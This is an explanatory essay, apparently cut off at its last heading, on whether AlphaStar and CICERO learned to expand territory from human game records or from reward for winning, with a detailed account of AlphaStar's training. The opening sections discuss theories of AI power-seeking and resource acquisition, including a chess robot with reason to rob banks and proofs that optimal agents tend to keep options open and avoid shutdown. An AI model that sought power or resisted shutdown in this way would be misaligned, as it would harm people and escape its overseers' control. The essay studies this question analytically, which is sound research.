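# Did AlphaStar and CICERO Learn to Expand from Human Game Records or from Reward?

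## What is in dispute, and what do the two games reward?

AlphaStar and CICERO are artificial intelligence (AI) programs that play strategy games against people. DeepMind built AlphaStar for StarCraft II, a computer game of war and economy. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) reported that it rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Meta built CICERO for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and conquest on a map of Europe. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) reported that it played 40 games anonymously in an online league and scored more than double the human players' average.

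AlphaStar and CICERO both take territory and hold it, and both learned partly from records of games between people. Since 2008 at the latest, researchers have disagreed about whether an AI system with an ordinary goal will gather resources and power as a means to that goal. A program's expansion would be some evidence that it will if the program expands because territory helps it win, but very little evidence if the program is copying the people in its training records. Copying is therefore a confound, because observing the expansion is not enough to tell which of the two caused it.

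Acquisitive behaviour here means taking and holding resources or territory, such as extra bases and workers in StarCraft or marked territories in Diplomacy. The term describes moves on a map and implies no motive.

### Acquisition as a means, or as an inheritance

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early and blunt argument that AI systems will tend to acquire resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) uses the word "drives" for tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, is a chess-playing robot that picks whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. More space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess, so the robot acquires them, and its goal includes no penalty for harming other people. *Rational agents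 have universal drives* (2013), a later text on his site, adds that money for chess books and tutors would help the robot, which gives it a reason to rob banks.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made the claim more exact. He calls an instrumental value (something useful as a means) convergent if attaining it would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Many intelligent agents are then likely to pursue it. He includes resource acquisition among these values. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug, whereas people file tax returns because doing so serves most of their goals, not because they have a drive to do it. An agent that lacks easy ways of acquiring more resources, or that competes with agents of similar power, may not find further expansion worthwhile. Matches in StarCraft and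 Diplomacy are contests between roughly equal players, so Bostrom's thesis predicts expansion there only where it helps a player win.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues instead, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, that the desire to dominate is a trait of one evolved species. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal comes from somewhere else. Human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because it evolved through natural selection, which is a competitive process. A machine need not have those goals.

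The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argue that people tend to conflate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance, but that intelligence no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. Female Asian elephants are intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates, so LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance is tied more closely to testosterone than to intelligence. They add that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set. The elephants are good evidence about dominance as an end in itself, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent would gather resources as a means to something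 else.

Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence and final goals vary independently, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis, and he grants that people often accumulate wealth for status, mates and influence. They disagree about whether an agent with a harmless goal and no inherited taste for domination would still acquire things because they are useful. Pinker does consider an AI system that pursues a harmless goal to ruinous lengths. He replies, without appealing to evolution, that people able to build such a system would test it before handing it control, and that a system clever enough to do the damage would be clever enough to weigh conflicting goals.

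Some of the later work is mathematical. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and ask which actions are best across many possible reward functions, or ways of assigning value to outcomes. For example, suppose every place an agent might end up has a random value between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one place gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose the better of two gets 2/3. The team proves that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where the agent can be destroyed or shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also finds that randomly chosen desires bias a rational agent towards some kinds of choice, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve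 its present desires.

These results concern ideally rational agents. Turner and colleagues explicitly left for later work the question of whether the results also apply to trained systems, such as game-playing programs.

### Why strategy games look like evidence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says that resources, information and open options can all be called power. On that reading, an extra base in StarCraft is a small amount of power, and an agent that builds one in order to win has sought power as a means to another goal. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong made a similar inference in a thread called *Instrumental convergence bounty*, which offered 100 dollars for a real example of instrumental convergence that nobody had built for the purpose. The commenter suggested taking any game with resources and checking whether an agent trained to play it gathers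 them, and thought AlphaStar "should definitely work".

AlphaStar has no ancestors, testosterone or rivals for mates. If it still expands, the goal of winning would seem to be the reason, as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict.

The human records undermine this inference. Evolution shaped the people whose matches AlphaStar learned to predict, even though it did not shape AlphaStar itself, and CICERO considered what people would do in its place when it planned its moves. Bostrom's own paper separates two ways to predict a machine's behaviour, either from convergent instrumental reasons or from inheritance, when builders create the machine from a human template. He has in mind a detailed emulation of a human brain. A network trained on game records copies people's moves, not their minds, but it could still pick up a habit of expanding from them.

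In the same thread, several people discussed Civilization IV, a game of building empires, and one pointed out that world conquest there is "just the actual goal". An agent that conquers because the rules define victory as conquest shows only that it can follow instructions. So even if AlphaStar and CICERO had learned without human data, how much their play could prove would depend on what their games reward.

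### What StarCraft II rewards

In AlphaStar's matches, two players start at different places on a map, each with one base and twelve workers, and act at the same time. Each player can see what the other is doing only near their own units. Workers carry minerals and gas back to the base, and the player spends these on more workers, on soldiers, on buildings that produce soldiers, or on another base.

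A base normally stands beside eight patches of minerals, and sixteen workers can gather from them at close to full efficiency. Each additional worker adds less, and the patches eventually run out. A player who wants a higher income therefore has to build another base beside fresh minerals, which players call an expansion. For two of the game's three races, an expansion costs 400 minerals, the price of eight basic infantry soldiers, and takes some time to pay for itself. Expanding early makes a player richer in a few minutes but weaker at first, so an opponent who spends everything on an immediate attack may win before the extra income arrives.

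A StarCraft player loses when all their buildings are destroyed or, more often in practice, when they concede. Bases, minerals and ground held don't count toward the result, and a player can win from a single base. Expansion is thus a means to winning in exactly Bostrom's sense, which makes StarCraft a better test than Diplomacy. AlphaStar's reinforcement learning mainly aimed to raise its win rate, though its designers added other training signals that came from human play.

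### What Diplomacy rewards

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power of the early twentieth century. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that AI researchers use. The map has 75 locations, and 34 of them are supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of units. Every centre supports one unit, so a player who gains a centre can raise another army or fleet, and a player who loses one must eventually disband a unit. Whoever holds 18 centres, a majority, wins outright.

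In Diplomacy, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit may hold, move to a neighbouring location, support another unit's move or defence, or help carry an army across water. Units are equally strong, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender, and a player usually needs support to take a defended centre. That support may come from another player's unit, so in the full game players spend each turn negotiating, though their promises are not binding. In the no-press version they send no messages and have to infer each other's intentions from the moves.

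Many games end without a majority, because the surviving players agree to a draw. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then use the sum-of-squares score. If C_i is the number of centres that player i holds, the player's share of the game is

C_i² / (C_1² + C_2² + … + C_7²)

Suppose the seven players hold 12, 10, 6, 4, 2, 0 and 0 centres. The squares add up to 144 + 100 + 36 + 16 + 4 = 300, and the leader scores 144/300, or 48%. If the leader takes one centre from the second-place player before the draw, the holdings become 13, 9, 6, 4 and 2, the squares add up to 306, and the leader scores 169/306, or 55%. That one centre out of 34 adds seven percentage points to the leader's score, nearly all of them from the runner-up, who drops from 33% to 26%. Had the leader taken the centre from the weakest survivor instead, the score would have been 169/322, or about 52%. Squaring gives a large holding more than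 its proportional share of the score, and the leader gains most by taking centres from the strongest rival.

If a draw instead gave every survivor an equal share, the five players in the example would get 20% each, and the leader would gain from a thirteenth centre only if it led to an outright win or eliminated another player.

The sum-of-squares rule also rewards gaining centres from the opening moves. At the start, six powers hold three centres each and one holds four, so a three-centre power would score 9/70, about 13%, if everyone agreed to end the game immediately. Capturing one of the twelve unowned centres, with all else unchanged, would raise its score to 16/77, about 21%.

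Like a StarCraft base, a supply centre helps a player expand, because it supports a unit that can take more centres. But the rules also count centres directly, both for a majority win and for a draw. Even an agent trained without any human games would therefore be poor evidence that unrelated goals lead to acquisition if all it did was collect supply centres. In the league CICERO joined, the number of centres each player held also determined the scores when a game was drawn or reached the turn limit.

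### How a program learns to play

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In AlphaStar and CICERO, neural networks represent policies, and training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve the policy by some measure. The choice of measure matters a good deal to whether the systems copied human players.

Imitation learning, also known as behavioural cloning or supervised learning, trains a network to match human play. The training program shows the network a moment from a recorded game, compares the network's probabilities with what the human player did next, and adjusts the parameters to make that action more probable. Training does not reward winning, so if players of a certain standard build a second base by a certain minute in 70% of games, a perfect imitator of those players will do the same, whether or not it is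 a good idea.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent on reward instead of agreement with human records. Reward is a number the agent receives for what happens in the game, such as one for a win and minus one for a loss. The agent plays, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the agent, so they improve as it does.

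Reward alone gives an untrained agent little guidance in a large game. Vinyals and colleagues put the number of possible choices at each step of StarCraft at about 10^26, in matches of thousands of actions. In their example, an agent has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might work better, but its clumsy first attempts to build and use them worsen its results, so it returns to ground units. Diplomacy poses a similar problem. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues show a position in which France does well unless Austria plays one of exactly two actions, and a random choice has about a one-in-a-million chance of being either one. Human records solve much of this problem by showing the agent sensible play from the start.

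CICERO's builders also used human game records because an agent trained only against itself may settle on conventions that its human allies do not share. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues stress that, for this reason, self-play loses a guarantee when cooperation matters. In a finite game between two players with strictly opposed interests, certain self-play methods approach a policy that no opponent can beat on average.

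The usual way to keep an agent near human play during reinforcement learning is a penalty built on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For an agent's policy p and a human-like policy q, one common form is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. Take a moment with only two options, and let human players build a new base 60% of the time and attack 40% of the time. An agent with the same probabilities has a divergence of zero. If it builds 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), about 0.23. If it almost stops expanding and builds only 1% of the time, the figure is about 0.86. A penalty proportional to this number pushes an agent that has given up expanding back towards the human rate, and only a large enough gain in matches won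 can outweigh the push. Human influence of this kind does not fade when imitation ends, as a mere starting point might.

### Three sources of acquisitive behaviour

An agent may expand because it copied people, because expanding helps it win, or because the rules reward territory directly. All three can operate at once, so it helps to ask what each predicts for an agent that learns from scratch, meaning from random starting parameters and without human game records.

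If copying is the whole explanation, an agent trained without human games has no examples of expansion to copy, so it should expand seldom, or at times and in places that look odd to a human player. For agents that are penalized for departing from human play, expansion should drift away from the human rate as designers lower the penalty.

If reward for winning drives expansion, expansion should come back. This may take a while, since extra income doesn't help an agent that cannot yet spend it, but expansion should become more regular as the agent gets stronger. It should also depend on circumstances, so a winning agent should expand later or not at all against opponents who attack very early, or on a map where a second base is hard to defend.

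An agent rewarded directly for territory should also learn to expand from scratch, and sooner than one rewarded for winning, because every supply centre raises its score without any long plan. Training without human games therefore cannot distinguish the two kinds of reward, but changing the scoring could. If draws were split equally, a Diplomacy agent should value a thirteenth centre less, but still somewhat, because that centre supports a unit and 18 centres still win the game.

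The entry that won the LessWrong bounty shows how hard these are to keep apart. A programmer had altered the chess engine Stockfish to value almost nothing except moving its own king up the board. When the engine looked only a few moves ahead, it marched the king forward at once. When it looked further ahead, it mostly attacked the opponent first and advanced the king late in the game, once the way was safe. Nobody had trained the altered engine to copy human attacks, and its aggression appears to serve the harmless goal of advancing the king. But some of the aggression may have come from the ordinary reward for winning at chess, because the programmer had left checkmate at infinite value. He agreed in the thread that removing the checkmate value was the right next step.

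A from-scratch experiment is also more informative if the agent expands than if it doesn't. Expansion by a strong agent that never saw a human game is hard to attribute to copying. The absence of expansion is ambiguous, because the agent may have failed to find a strategy that would have been rewarded, as with the aircraft. If a weak agent never expands, the result does little to settle the question.

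People can still influence an agent that trains without human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues note that earlier work on Dota, a team battle game, managed its huge number of possible actions through reward shaping, which adds extra rewards that experts design by hand. If such an agent earns reward for each piece of gold it picks up, it is directly rewarded for gathering gold because people chose to reward that.

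## Where did human replays enter AlphaStar's training?

Vinyals and colleagues gave an AlphaStar agent +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end of the match, and the game itself gave no reward for minerals, workers or bases. They also left out the discount that reinforcement learning often applies, which makes a reward worth less the longer it takes to arrive and would lead an agent to prefer quick wins. A win after twenty-five minutes on four bases therefore counts exactly as much as a win after five minutes on one, so the result by itself does not favour expanding early, late or never.

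Replays, which are recordings of human matches, favoured some choices over others. AlphaStar's agents first learned from these replays. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October account of the finished system, explains that the team also biased the agents towards human strategies throughout self-play. Short accounts tend to mention the replays only at the start of training. For example, DeepMind's (2019) January post on a preliminary version accurately described the network as "initially trained by supervised learning" on human games, but readers could easily conclude that the agents later learned on their own.

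### Why the human influence had to last

The designers wanted human games mainly to solve the exploration problem, which also keeps a ground-fighting agent from learning to use aircraft. Choi, one of the system's lead developers, adds in the master's thesis *AlphaStar* (2020) that an attack with invisible aircraft takes a series of correct steps, and that a player who misses any of them does worse than one who never tries the attack.

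Expansion is a milder case of the same difficulty. An agent that builds a second base but leaves it without workers has wasted its money, and even an agent that runs the base well learns only at the end of the match whether the base was worth the cost.

Imitation can get an agent past this obstacle, but reinforcement learning may then undo the benefit. DeepMind explained that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so a naive learner concentrates on those and stops practising the rest, which makes the rest look worse and worse. The team therefore needed the agents to keep trying human strategies throughout training.

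### Nearly a million matches to copy

The first stage of training was imitation learning on 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players, those rated above 3,500 on match-making rating (MMR), the game's ranking score. Vinyals and colleagues trained one network for each of the game's three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg. At each step the network received what the player could see and gave probabilities for every part of the next action: what to do, with which units, where, and how long to wait before the next observation.

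Training adjusted the network's parameters to reduce the KL divergence between the human action and the network's probabilities. For a single recorded action, this loss equals ln(1/p), where p is the probability the network gave that action. If a player builds a second base when the network gave that action a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. At a probability of 0.6, it would be about 0.5. Each new base in the 971,000 replays therefore made the network more likely to build a base in similar situations, at a similar place and time.

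The team then fine-tuned the networks, training them further on a narrower set of 16,000 replays, all of matches won by players above 6,200 MMR. In Protoss against Protoss matches, this raised the win rate from 87% to 96% against the strongest built-in computer opponent the team used.

Selecting winners' games for fine-tuning meant that match results influenced the imitation stage. If strong winners expand earlier than other players, fine-tuning makes the network expand earlier too, and its play alone is not enough to tell whether it learned a human fashion or a sound plan. The fine-tuned agents still reached only 3,947 MMR as Terran, 3,607 as Protoss and 3,544 as Zerg, close to the bottom of the range of players in the larger dataset. They could build every unit in the game and played differently from match to match, and this variety was what the designers most wanted from this stage.

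Human replays influenced AlphaStar even earlier, through the design of its network. The team chose and tuned the components of the architecture by how well they performed in supervised learning, which favored designs that predicted human play well. This influence was probably too diffuse to produce a specific habit such as expanding, but it means that no part of AlphaStar's development was entirely free of human games.

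### Paying an agent to follow one person's opening

The team also extracted a statistic, z, from each player's side of a replay. It consists of a build order, which lists the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed, and cumulative statistics, which record which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the match. The network received z as an extra input during imitation, so it learned which actions go with which plan. If z lists a second base next, the network can predict one with much more confidence than it could from the state of the match alone.

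During reinforcement learning, the team drew a z at random from the human data and gave it to a main agent, one of three (one for each race) meant to play against people. The agent then earned pseudo-rewards for following that plan. The pseudo-reward for the build order depended on the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into another. The pseudo-reward for the cumulative statistics depended on the Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ between two lists of equal length.

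In an illustrative example with six items instead of 20, a sampled human Terran player built a supply depot, a barracks, a gas refinery, a second base and then two soldiers.

| Who | Order of construction | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled human | depot, barracks, refinery, **second base**, soldier, soldier | – |
| Agent that copies the order | depot, barracks, refinery, **second base**, soldier, soldier | 0 |
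| Agent that omits the base | depot, barracks, refinery, soldier, soldier, soldier | 1 |
| Agent that delays the base | depot, barracks, refinery, soldier, soldier, **second base** | 2 |

Leaving out the base increases the distance from 0 to 1, so the agent loses some pseudo-reward even if the extra soldier helps it win. Delaying the base increases the distance more than omitting it does, because plain edit distance counts the base as missing from one place and surplus in another. So while the build-order pseudo-reward was active, training directly rewarded an agent for expanding at the same point in the build order as a particular person had. This was not necessarily the same minute of the game, since the build order as the article defines it does not record the minute.

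The cumulative statistics probably added little pressure to expand. A player begins the match with a base, so a list of the types of building present is the same whether the player finishes with one base or four. The list could still reward the advanced units and upgrades that a player with more resources can get.

When the sampled player had attacked from a single base, the agent earned more pseudo-reward by not expanding. The team used the same method, with z fixed to plans chosen by hand, to train test opponents on 17 strategies, including the cannon rush, an early attack in which a player builds gun emplacements near the opponent's base. Averaged over many draws of z, the build-order pseudo-reward pulled the agent towards the human mix of greedy and aggressive openings.

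Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25%, so the build-order reward was absent about three-quarters of the time. The match result always counted, so an agent that followed its human plan perfectly but lost still received −1 for the loss.

### A penalty that stayed on

Even when the pseudo-rewards were off, training remained tied to human play. Vinyals and colleagues started every agent from the supervised agent's parameters, then penalized it throughout reinforcement learning when its action probabilities differed from the supervised agent's, as measured by the KL divergence between the two policies. Training minimized a weighted sum of the terms for winning, the terms for the pseudo-rewards, this penalty, and a standard term that discourages an agent from becoming too predictable.

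How strongly the penalty protected a human habit depends on its weight in that sum and on the order of the two policies, because KL divergence is not symmetrical. The article states neither in its text and refers readers to separate pseudocode. The order could matter a great deal for expansion. Take again a moment at which human players build a base 60% of the time and attack 40% of the time:

| Agent's probability of building | Divergence with the agent's policy first | Divergence with the human policy first |
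|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.86 | 2.09 |
| 0% | 0.92 | infinite |

If the agent's policy comes first in the KL divergence, the penalty for never expanding is 0.92 times the weight, and the agent will stop expanding if attacking wins enough extra matches. If the human policy comes first, the penalty grows without limit as the probability of expanding approaches zero, so reinforcement learning can make expansion rare but cannot eliminate it. In both cases, a small weight would leave the agent much freer than a large one.

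The reward for the match result competes with this penalty. It works through a second output of the network, the value function, which estimates from the current position how the match will end, on a scale from −1 to +1. If the estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.2 when an agent commits to a new base, training makes that action more probable. A reward that arrives only at the end of a match can therefore teach an agent to expand in the first minutes.

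A second base helps only an agent that can use it. When reinforcement learning began, AlphaStar was already rated above 84% of human players, though below most of the players it had copied, so it could presumably staff a second base and spend the income. So even where match results reinforced expanding, that learning depended on skills from the replays. An agent without those skills might have tried a second base, done badly and learned to avoid it.

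Some evidence suggests that other human habits survived reinforcement learning. AlphaStar's interface let it select any set of its units anywhere on the map, which people can do less flexibly, and target places outside its camera view more accurately than people can. Vinyals and colleagues report that the agent did not seem to exploit these abilities "because of the human prior", meaning the preferences it had learned from human data. They report no experiment to support that explanation, and Dario Wünsch, the professional player whose assessment they cite, was a member of the team. If they are right, though, AlphaStar neglected potentially useful abilities after 44 days of reinforcement learning because people do not play that way. A habit that people do have, and that often helps them win, should have been easier to keep.

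### Opponents that kept returning to human play

AlphaStar's agents trained in a league, a growing pool of opponents made up of agents still in training and frozen copies of earlier ones. According to DeepMind, the league initially contained only agents trained by supervised learning. Twelve agents then trained at once: three main agents, three main exploiters that looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six league exploiters that looked for strategies no agent in the league could beat.

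Exploiters returned to their starting parameters during training, but main agents never did. A main exploiter trained until it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games or reached a limit of four billion steps. The team then added a frozen copy to the league and reset the exploiter to the supervised agent. League exploiters had a limit of two billion steps and a 25% chance of a reset after each copy. Vinyals and colleagues report that each agent trained at about 50,000 steps a second, so four billion steps would take roughly 22 hours. Over 44 days, each main exploiter would therefore have started again from human play dozens of times.

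Without the resets, human-like opponents would have largely disappeared from the main agents' training. Main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against frozen players from the whole league, facing harder opponents more often and never facing those they always beat. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and older main agents they had forgotten how to beat. The early copies, which were closest to the supervised agent, would have become easy to beat and so rarely chosen, while the exploiters brought new attacks that had begun as imitations of people.

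This influence on expansion is indirect, because a main agent is rewarded for beating an exploiter, not for resembling it. If an exploiter learns to punish an early second base, the main agent may win more by delaying its own or defending it better. If the exploiter plays slowly, the main agent may win more by expanding sooner. The resulting timing would suit opponents descended from human players, but the main agent would have learned it because it wins, so Bostrom would still count it as acquisition for instrumental reasons.

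### What loosened the tie

Three choices gave the agents some independence from the recorded plans. In the imitation stage, the team set z to zero 10% of the time, so the network also learned to act without a plan. During reinforcement learning, the agents sometimes trained without z and could choose their own strategy. The agents that played people on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online matchmaking service, all played without z. They were not given a human build order or rewarded for following one, so when they expanded in those matches, they were not following a particular person's plan.

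An agent without z could still be close to human play. Suppose that 60% of the players in the replays expand at some point and 40% attack. Given a plan to expand, the supervised network should do so almost every time, and given a plan to attack, almost never. With z blank, it should give expanding a probability of about 60%. The penalty during reinforcement learning pulled an unconditional agent towards such a blend of human openings. The agent also had a single network for its race, so whatever it learned while earning pseudo-rewards changed the same parameters that it later used on Battle.net.

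Professional players nevertheless found its play unfamiliar. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said in DeepMind's October account that its strategies and style were "entirely its own". DeepMind chose which professionals' comments to publish, and none are about when or how often AlphaStar built new bases. An agent can also be original in its choice of units and tactics while keeping a conventional economy. The team's experiments removing the human data piece by piece are better evidence of how much AlphaStar depended on that data.

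## How much of AlphaStar's play came from reward rather than replays?

Vinyals and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system and measures how much worse it performs, to find out what each use of the human replays contributed. Their setup was smaller than the one behind the agents on Battle.net. Every match was Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction, and the league held only main agents, with no exploiters. These agents played half their games against their current selves and half against past versions, meeting the hardest ones most often. Each run stopped after 10 billion steps, which is about 56 hours of training at the full system's speed, compared with 44 days for the final agents.

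The team rated each agent on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. The test opponents were the 17 agents with hand-picked strategies, plus the first 20 main agents and the first 20 league exploiters that full training produced for Protoss. The team set zero on the scale as the rating of a bot that never acts.

| Player | Use of human games | Elo |
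|---|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | none | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | none | 149 |
| Built-in "Very Easy" bot | none | 418 |
| Built-in "Elite" bot | none | 603 |
| Supervised agent, no reinforcement learning | imitation | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning | starts from the supervised agent | 1,020 |
| Reinforcement learning | the same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| Reinforcement learning | the same, plus the statistic z | 1,540 |

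Without replays, the agent hardly learned to play. It did better than a bot that does nothing but finished 269 points below the game's easiest built-in opponent. The supervised agent, which was trained without any reward for winning, finished 333 points above the Elite bot. Removing the human data lowered performance by almost 1,400 points, more than any other change in these experiments. The worst method of choosing the agents' opponents lowered it by about 400.

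Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the exploration problem that led them to use replays. A rough calculation shows how that problem would affect expansion. Suppose a Protoss agent must make ten particular choices in a row to save 400 minerals, send a worker to a good site and build a base there, and an untrained agent makes each choice one time in ten. It would complete the sequence about once in 10 billion attempts, and the whole experiment allowed 10 billion steps. A single success would also teach it very little, since the only reward comes at the end of the match.

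In this experiment, reward alone produced an agent that could barely play, which weakens AlphaStar as evidence that a reward for winning makes a program gather resources. But the result doesn't show that AlphaStar copied its expansion from human players, because Elo measures strength and the team published no count of the bases this agent built. Even if the agent never built a new base, it may have been too weak to benefit from one.

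The rating of 149 is also weak evidence of how well agents can learn without human games. The agent received about a nineteenth of a final agent's training, and the team had chosen the parts of its network for how well they imitated people. StarCraft agents with other designs have learned without replays.

### Why the contributions do not add up

Reward's share of the result depends on which agent one starts from. The supervised agent's rating rises from 936 to 1,540, a gain of 604 points, when reinforcement learning and the human data used to support it are added. Adding human data to reinforcement learning raises the rating from 149 to 1,540, so by this measure reward accounts for less than a tenth of the total. Reinforcement learning achieved much more with human data than without it, so no single percentage divides the result between reward and human data.

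An agent that began with the supervised agent's parameters and then trained on reward alone gained only 84 points. Adding a penalty for departing from human play gained another 380, and adding z gained 140 more. So most of the benefit of reinforcement learning appeared only when training also kept the agent close to human strategies. This fits DeepMind's explanation that a naive learner drops strategies that are slow to improve.

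A result about speed supports the same conclusion. Agents became weaker when the researchers let them issue more actions per minute than AlphaStar's normal limit. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that the agents may have spent their training refining their control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies.

An expansion costs money immediately and pays off later, so a naive learner might drop the strategy. If so, the human penalty may explain why AlphaStar kept trying expansions long enough to learn how to profit from them, and the match result may explain why it kept building them. The ablation doesn't test this directly. The agent rated 1,020 would be a good test because it began with human knowledge of expanding and was free to abandon it, but the team published only its rating.

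### What 44 days of reinforcement learning changed

The full system improved far more than the agents in the ablation. On Battle.net, the supervised agents averaged 3,699 MMR across the three races. After 27 days of league training, AlphaStar was in the top 0.5% of players. After 44 days it reached 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, an average gain of about 2,350 points. In Blizzard's rating model, a player rated d points higher wins with probability Φ(d/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If that formula held over so wide a gap, the supervised agent would win fewer than one match in 50,000 against the final one.

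The gain from reinforcement learning also differed by race. Terran was the strongest after imitation, but Protoss gained the most, about 2,670 points, and finished first.

None of this shows that the final agents expanded more, because an agent can climb 2,000 points by fighting better with the same income. The team tracked what the agents built, and the mix of units changed throughout league training. Their chart of Protoss units leaves out workers for clarity and scales each count against the most common unit, so it doesn't show how large the agents' economies were. Another chart compares the units that the supervised and final Protoss agents built in games against themselves, but neither chart counts bases.

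Professional players who faced the preliminary, Protoss-only version of AlphaStar found its play both familiar and unfamiliar. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz told DeepMind that he hadn't expected its "very human style of gameplay". Dario "TLO" Wünsch said that it turned well-known strategies on their heads. Both impressions can be accurate if training with reward selected among human strategies and modified some of them.

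### From quick attacks to extra workers

The best sign that reward changed AlphaStar's economy is in DeepMind's January 2019 post on the preliminary version. Early in its 14 days of league training, the agents favoured risky surprise attacks that players call "cheesy", such as the cannon rush and a quick attack with invisible soldiers called Dark Templars. As training went on, the agents discarded these for other strategies, such as gaining economic strength by "over-extending a base with more workers".

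AlphaStar overcrowded its minerals with workers, which professionals usually avoid. *A Treatise on the Economy of SCII* explains that players by convention keep only 16 workers on a base's minerals whenever another base has room. The fan site TL.net, in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, listed the overcrowding among the decisions that professionals would consider questionable.

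A program that only copied strong players should not have come to build more workers than those players do. The order of events also fits the explanation that the agents built larger economies because this helped them win. A larger economy helps only once an agent can survive the early attacks, and the agents turned to it after rushes had stopped winning. DeepMind compares the sequence to the way people discovered new StarCraft strategies over the years.

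The extra workers may also have helped the agents win by limiting the damage from raids. In the same passage, DeepMind describes agents that sacrificed two flying units, called Oracles, to disrupt the opponent's workers. With spare workers, a base could keep mining near full speed after a raid killed some of them. If this guess is right, the agents learned to build the surplus by playing against opponents that raided them.

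The evidence is limited, however. DeepMind gives no worker counts for the supervised agents or the later ones. The replays came from the public ladder, where weaker players may build too many workers through inattention, so the supervised agents may already have overbuilt them. Some agents in that version also had extra objectives, such as winning with more of a particular kind of unit. DeepMind doesn't say whether any of these objectives involved workers, but if one did, the habit would be a result of the designers' choices. Building extra workers also isn't the same as taking territory. Surplus workers give a player more reason to build another base, but the post doesn't say that the agents did so.

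### Rewarding an agent for human wins

In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) separated reward from self-play differently, by using offline reinforcement learning. In this method, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded games and plays none of its own during training. Their agents trained on about 1.4 million human games by players rated above 3,500 MMR, each with its result. The agents therefore learned from wins and losses, but all the positions and actions they studied came from human games.

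Training began with imitation, and the team also trained a value function on the human games. An imitator starts a new base as often as people did. An offline reinforcement learner does so more often if the value function's estimated chance of winning tends to rise after people start one, and it attacks early less often if the estimate tends to fall after an early attack.

This method can strengthen the human habits that go with winning, but it can't discover by trial a strategy that no recorded player used. It can also credit an action with wins that have another cause. If skilled players tend to expand early, early expansion will look good partly because of their skill. Mathieu and colleagues make a related point when they call the match result a weak signal, because the winner of a game between two weak players would consistently lose to the loser of a professional game.

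The offline agents needed to stay close to human play for training to work. When the value function changed along with the agent's policy, the agent's win rate rose and then fell as its play moved away from the human record. A value function fixed on human play prevented this. Agents trained with deep Q-learning, a common method that estimates the worth of each possible action, never won a game against a strong built-in bot.

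Mathieu and colleagues then rated all the agents on an Elo scale where that bot's rating is 1,000. This scale is unrelated to the one in the ablation.

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human games | 1,380 |
| Imitation, then fine-tuning on strong winners' games | 1,485 |
| Three offline reinforcement learning agents | 1,548 to 1,578 |
| AlphaStar's fine-tuned supervised agents, one network per race | 1,545 |
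| AlphaStar's final agents | 2,968 |

The offline agents won 90% to 93% of their games against a version of AlphaStar's supervised agent that played all three races. That overstates the gain from offline learning, because the new imitation agent was already much better than the old one after fine-tuning. Offline learning gained 168 to 198 points over the new imitation agent before fine-tuning, and less than 100 over the fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned version had also used match results, since its extra training came only from winners' games.

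AlphaStar's final agents were rated about 1,400 points above the best offline agent. They used several orders of magnitude more computing power and a separate network for each race, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of self-play alone. Still, it seems unlikely that an agent could have come near them by choosing more carefully among recorded human actions, so much of their strength must have come from playing.

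Two of the offline agents applied reinforcement learning only to the type of action and the wait before the next one. They learned the rest, such as where to place a building, by imitation. Starting a new base is a type of action, so these agents could have learned to expand more often or at a different time than people. Mathieu and colleagues measured whether the agents won, but not how often they expanded.

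### Reward on a smaller budget

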